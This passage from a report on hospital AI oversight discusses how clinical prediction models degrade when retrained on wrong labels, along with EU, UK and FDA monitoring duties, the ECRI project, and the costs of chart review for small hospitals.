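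The second duty addresses feedback loops more directly than the FDA's questions do. It clearly covers a model that updates itself with each new patient, but it may not cover one that stays fixed for a year until the vendor releases a retrained version, even though the same loop can develop.

As adopted in 2024, the Act would apply these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest.

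The UK, which has no equivalent of the AI Act, regulates this software through its medical device rules. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stronger duties to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents. Monitoring and reporting can catch a device that visibly fails, but the duties do not specifically require anyone to check the labels used in retraining.

Regulators are also trying to agree on change plans internationally. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum published its final principles on 6 August 2026. The principles apply only to changes in device software. Harvey writes in *Sharp focus* (2026) that the UK, EU and US spent the year shifting oversight of medical AI from approval towards real-world use, but warns that this will help only if someone enforces and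 funds the monitoring.

### The ECRI project

On 18 November 2026, ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, announced that the FDA had contracted ECRI to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in everyday use. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help build the framework. Schabacker gave no timetable or contract value and named no participating hospitals.

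Yesil (2026) reports in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* that the participating hospitals will form an advisory group, with recruitment open until March 2027. ECRI will analyse 12 months of data from deployed devices and publish the results in reports and interactive dashboards. The project gives ECRI no immediate power to enforce standards.

A dashboard's ability to detect learning drift will depend on the labels that hospitals supply. If US hospitals vary as much in their sepsis coding as the German ones did, a dashboard based on their codes could show large differences in performance between hospitals where the model works equally well. It could also give a good score to a model that had learned a hospital's coding errors. Reviewing a sample of charts from each hospital would make the comparison much more reliable.

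### What is known about practice

Evidence on how hospitals and developers oversee models after launch is limited, and much of it concerns what they report rather than what they do.

In *A scoping review of AI/ML algorithm updating practices for model continuity* (2025), Otokiti, Shi and colleagues examined 390 studies of clinical models published between March 2020 and December 2021. Only 9% mentioned plans or methods for updating the model. But 98% of the models were still in research, and a team with no immediate plan to deploy a model has little reason to describe how it would maintain it. The figure shows that developers rarely considered updates at an early stage, but it is weak evidence of what hospitals do today.

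*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a smaller review, which it does not attribute to named authors, covering 12 studies of deployed systems. Nearly all the studies had involved clinicians in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to continue overseeing the model after launch.

The evidence is too weak to support Yesil's conclusion that oversight disappears once the software goes live. A hospital may have a monitoring committee that its researchers did not mention in a paper about accuracy. Twelve studies are also too few to give a precise figure. Even if they were a random sample of deployments and none had formal oversight, the true share with oversight could be as high as about 22%.

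There is also little evidence from before launch. Lunde (2026) found that only 12 of the 1,357 AI devices reviewed had posted results from registered trials. The American Hospital Association's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) cites a study of recalls whose lead author said the "vast majority" of recalled AI devices had not been through clinical trials. The 510(k) route does not generally require them. A hospital comparing a retrained model with the original may therefore have little independent evidence about the original.

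### Who can switch a model off

Schabacker urged hospitals to settle who has this authority before they introduce a tool. Health Data Management distinguishes three decisions: overriding the tool for one patient, suspending it across a unit, and bringing it back into use. The bedside clinician can make the first decision immediately. The other two affect many patients, so the hospital needs to name someone who can act at night and at weekends.

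The hardest decision after a labelling fault is whether to bring the tool back, because a model that has learned from wrong labels can run normally and still miss patients. A broken data feed is easier to judge, since it either works again or does not. Whoever restarts the model needs either evidence from reviewed charts or a version from before the fault.

Many models come from outside vendors, so the hospital often cannot obtain that earlier version on its own. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers whether they will have criteria or a plan for returning to a previous version, and whether users will be able to opt out of an update. Hospitals could ask for both in their contracts, even for software the FDA does not regulate.

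A sensible division of the other work depends on who has the necessary information.

| Task | Who is best placed to do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Report changes in coding, testing or note-taking | Hospital | The vendor may see only the resulting records |
| Confirm a sample of labels | Hospital | Its clinicians can read the full charts |
| Announce each retraining and its data sources | Vendor | Staff may not notice that the model has changed |
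| Score the same patients with the old and new versions | Vendor | It has both versions |
| Accept or refuse an update | Hospital | It knows which lost alerts would matter locally |

Without such an agreement, the vendor may assume that the labels are correct because the records came from a hospital, while the hospital assumes that the vendor cleaned the records before retraining. When a hospital builds its own model, the same staff may supply the records and retrain the model, so an independent reviewer is useful.

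### Why incident reports may not show the harm

Research on retraining with wrong labels consists mainly of simulations and studies of past records, which measure missed cases and false alarms but do not trace injuries to individual patients. Incident reports are also poorly suited to finding injuries caused by this fault.

The most common effect of learning drift is that the model fails to alert staff when it should. Staff can report a false alarm because they see it, but they see nothing when an alert is missing. If the patient deteriorates, staff may reasonably conclude that the warning signs were subtle.

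Even a thorough investigation may be unable to show that retraining caused a missed case. In the validation example, the original model misses 40 of 100 true cases and the retrained model misses 62. For any one of those 62 patients, there is about a two in three chance that the original model would have missed the case too. To find out, the investigator would have to run the original model on the patient's record, which is possible only if someone has kept that version. The investigator would also need the training data to link the lost alert to wrong labels.

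False alarms that come true are even less likely to generate a report, because the record appears to confirm them.

Reporting systems also have gaps. The FDA asks makers how they will track misdiagnoses that do not qualify as adverse events, which suggests that ordinary reports would miss some of them. ECRI has raised concerns about the lack of mandatory reporting for software outside device regulation (Pennic, 2026, *ECRI Urges Congress to Strengthen Regulatory Transparency*).

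ECRI has extended its problem reporting network to AI and has started to receive reports. It asks clinicians to report any incident in which an AI tool may have contributed to an error, then investigates and shares its findings with them. These reports would be more useful for detecting learning drift if they included the model's version and the date it was last retrained. Few reports would still be weak evidence of safety, because staff only report a tool if they suspect it.

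### Stricter duties and small hospitals

The case for stricter duties rests largely on how hard this fault is for hospitals to notice. In most markets, customers can tell when a product gets worse and switch to another. But a hospital whose model has learned from wrong labels may see fewer alerts, a stable AUC and good agreement with its records, so it has little reason to complain. The vendor has little commercial incentive to pay for chart review. Voluntary guidance does not change those incentives much, and it does not apply to exempt software.

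*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman, 2025), a proposal from the Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, would add checks after launch only for AI devices whose outputs raise objective concerns about consistency. Coleman cites Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, who has said that the agency cannot oversee AI on its own after launch. Under the plan, some devices would be periodically revalidated without revealing their code to hospitals or patient data to their makers. Makers and hospitals would also monitor the performance of devices whose programming makes their outputs unpredictable.

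This approach keeps costs down, but it could miss learning drift. A model that has learned to underestimate risk at one hospital site can still give the same patient the same low score every time. Revalidation would catch the fault only if the hospital used confirmed labels.

Hospitals have their own objections to broad duties. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025) responded to an FDA request for comments on measuring real-world performance. According to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the association asked the agency to focus on higher-risk devices and to address shortages of infrastructure and resources, particularly at rural hospitals and at safety-net hospitals, which treat many patients who cannot pay.

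The workload figures support the hospitals' position on chart review. A reference set of 1,000 charts takes 500 clinician-hours, whatever the hospital's size. Renewing the set annually takes 1.5 minutes of clinicians' time per admission at a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year. At a hospital with 1,000 admissions, it takes 30 minutes per admission, and clinicians have to review every patient's chart. If the hospital added a second model that predicts a different outcome, clinicians would have to reread many of the same charts for new evidence.

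Vendors face fixed costs too. *Beyond the Algorithm*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, argues that continuing regulatory duties create barriers to entry and concentrate the market. A more concentrated market could make labelling faults more serious, because one vendor's mistake would reach more hospitals.

Cost is a much weaker argument against simpler duties. Even a small hospital without its own team of data scientists can count its recorded outcomes each month, name someone who can suspend the model, and tell the vendor when the hospital's coding rules change. A vendor can keep the previous version of the model and tell hospitals when it retrains the model.

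Small hospitals could also share the chart review. If ten hospitals with the same model each reviewed 100 charts, the work would fall to 50 clinician-hours per hospital, and together they would have about 100 true cases. That is enough to detect a large loss of sensitivity across the group, but each hospital would contribute only about ten cases. If the model missed 30% of the cases at one hospital, reviewers there would find about three missed cases, which is too few for a reliable estimate but enough to justify reading more of that hospital's charts.
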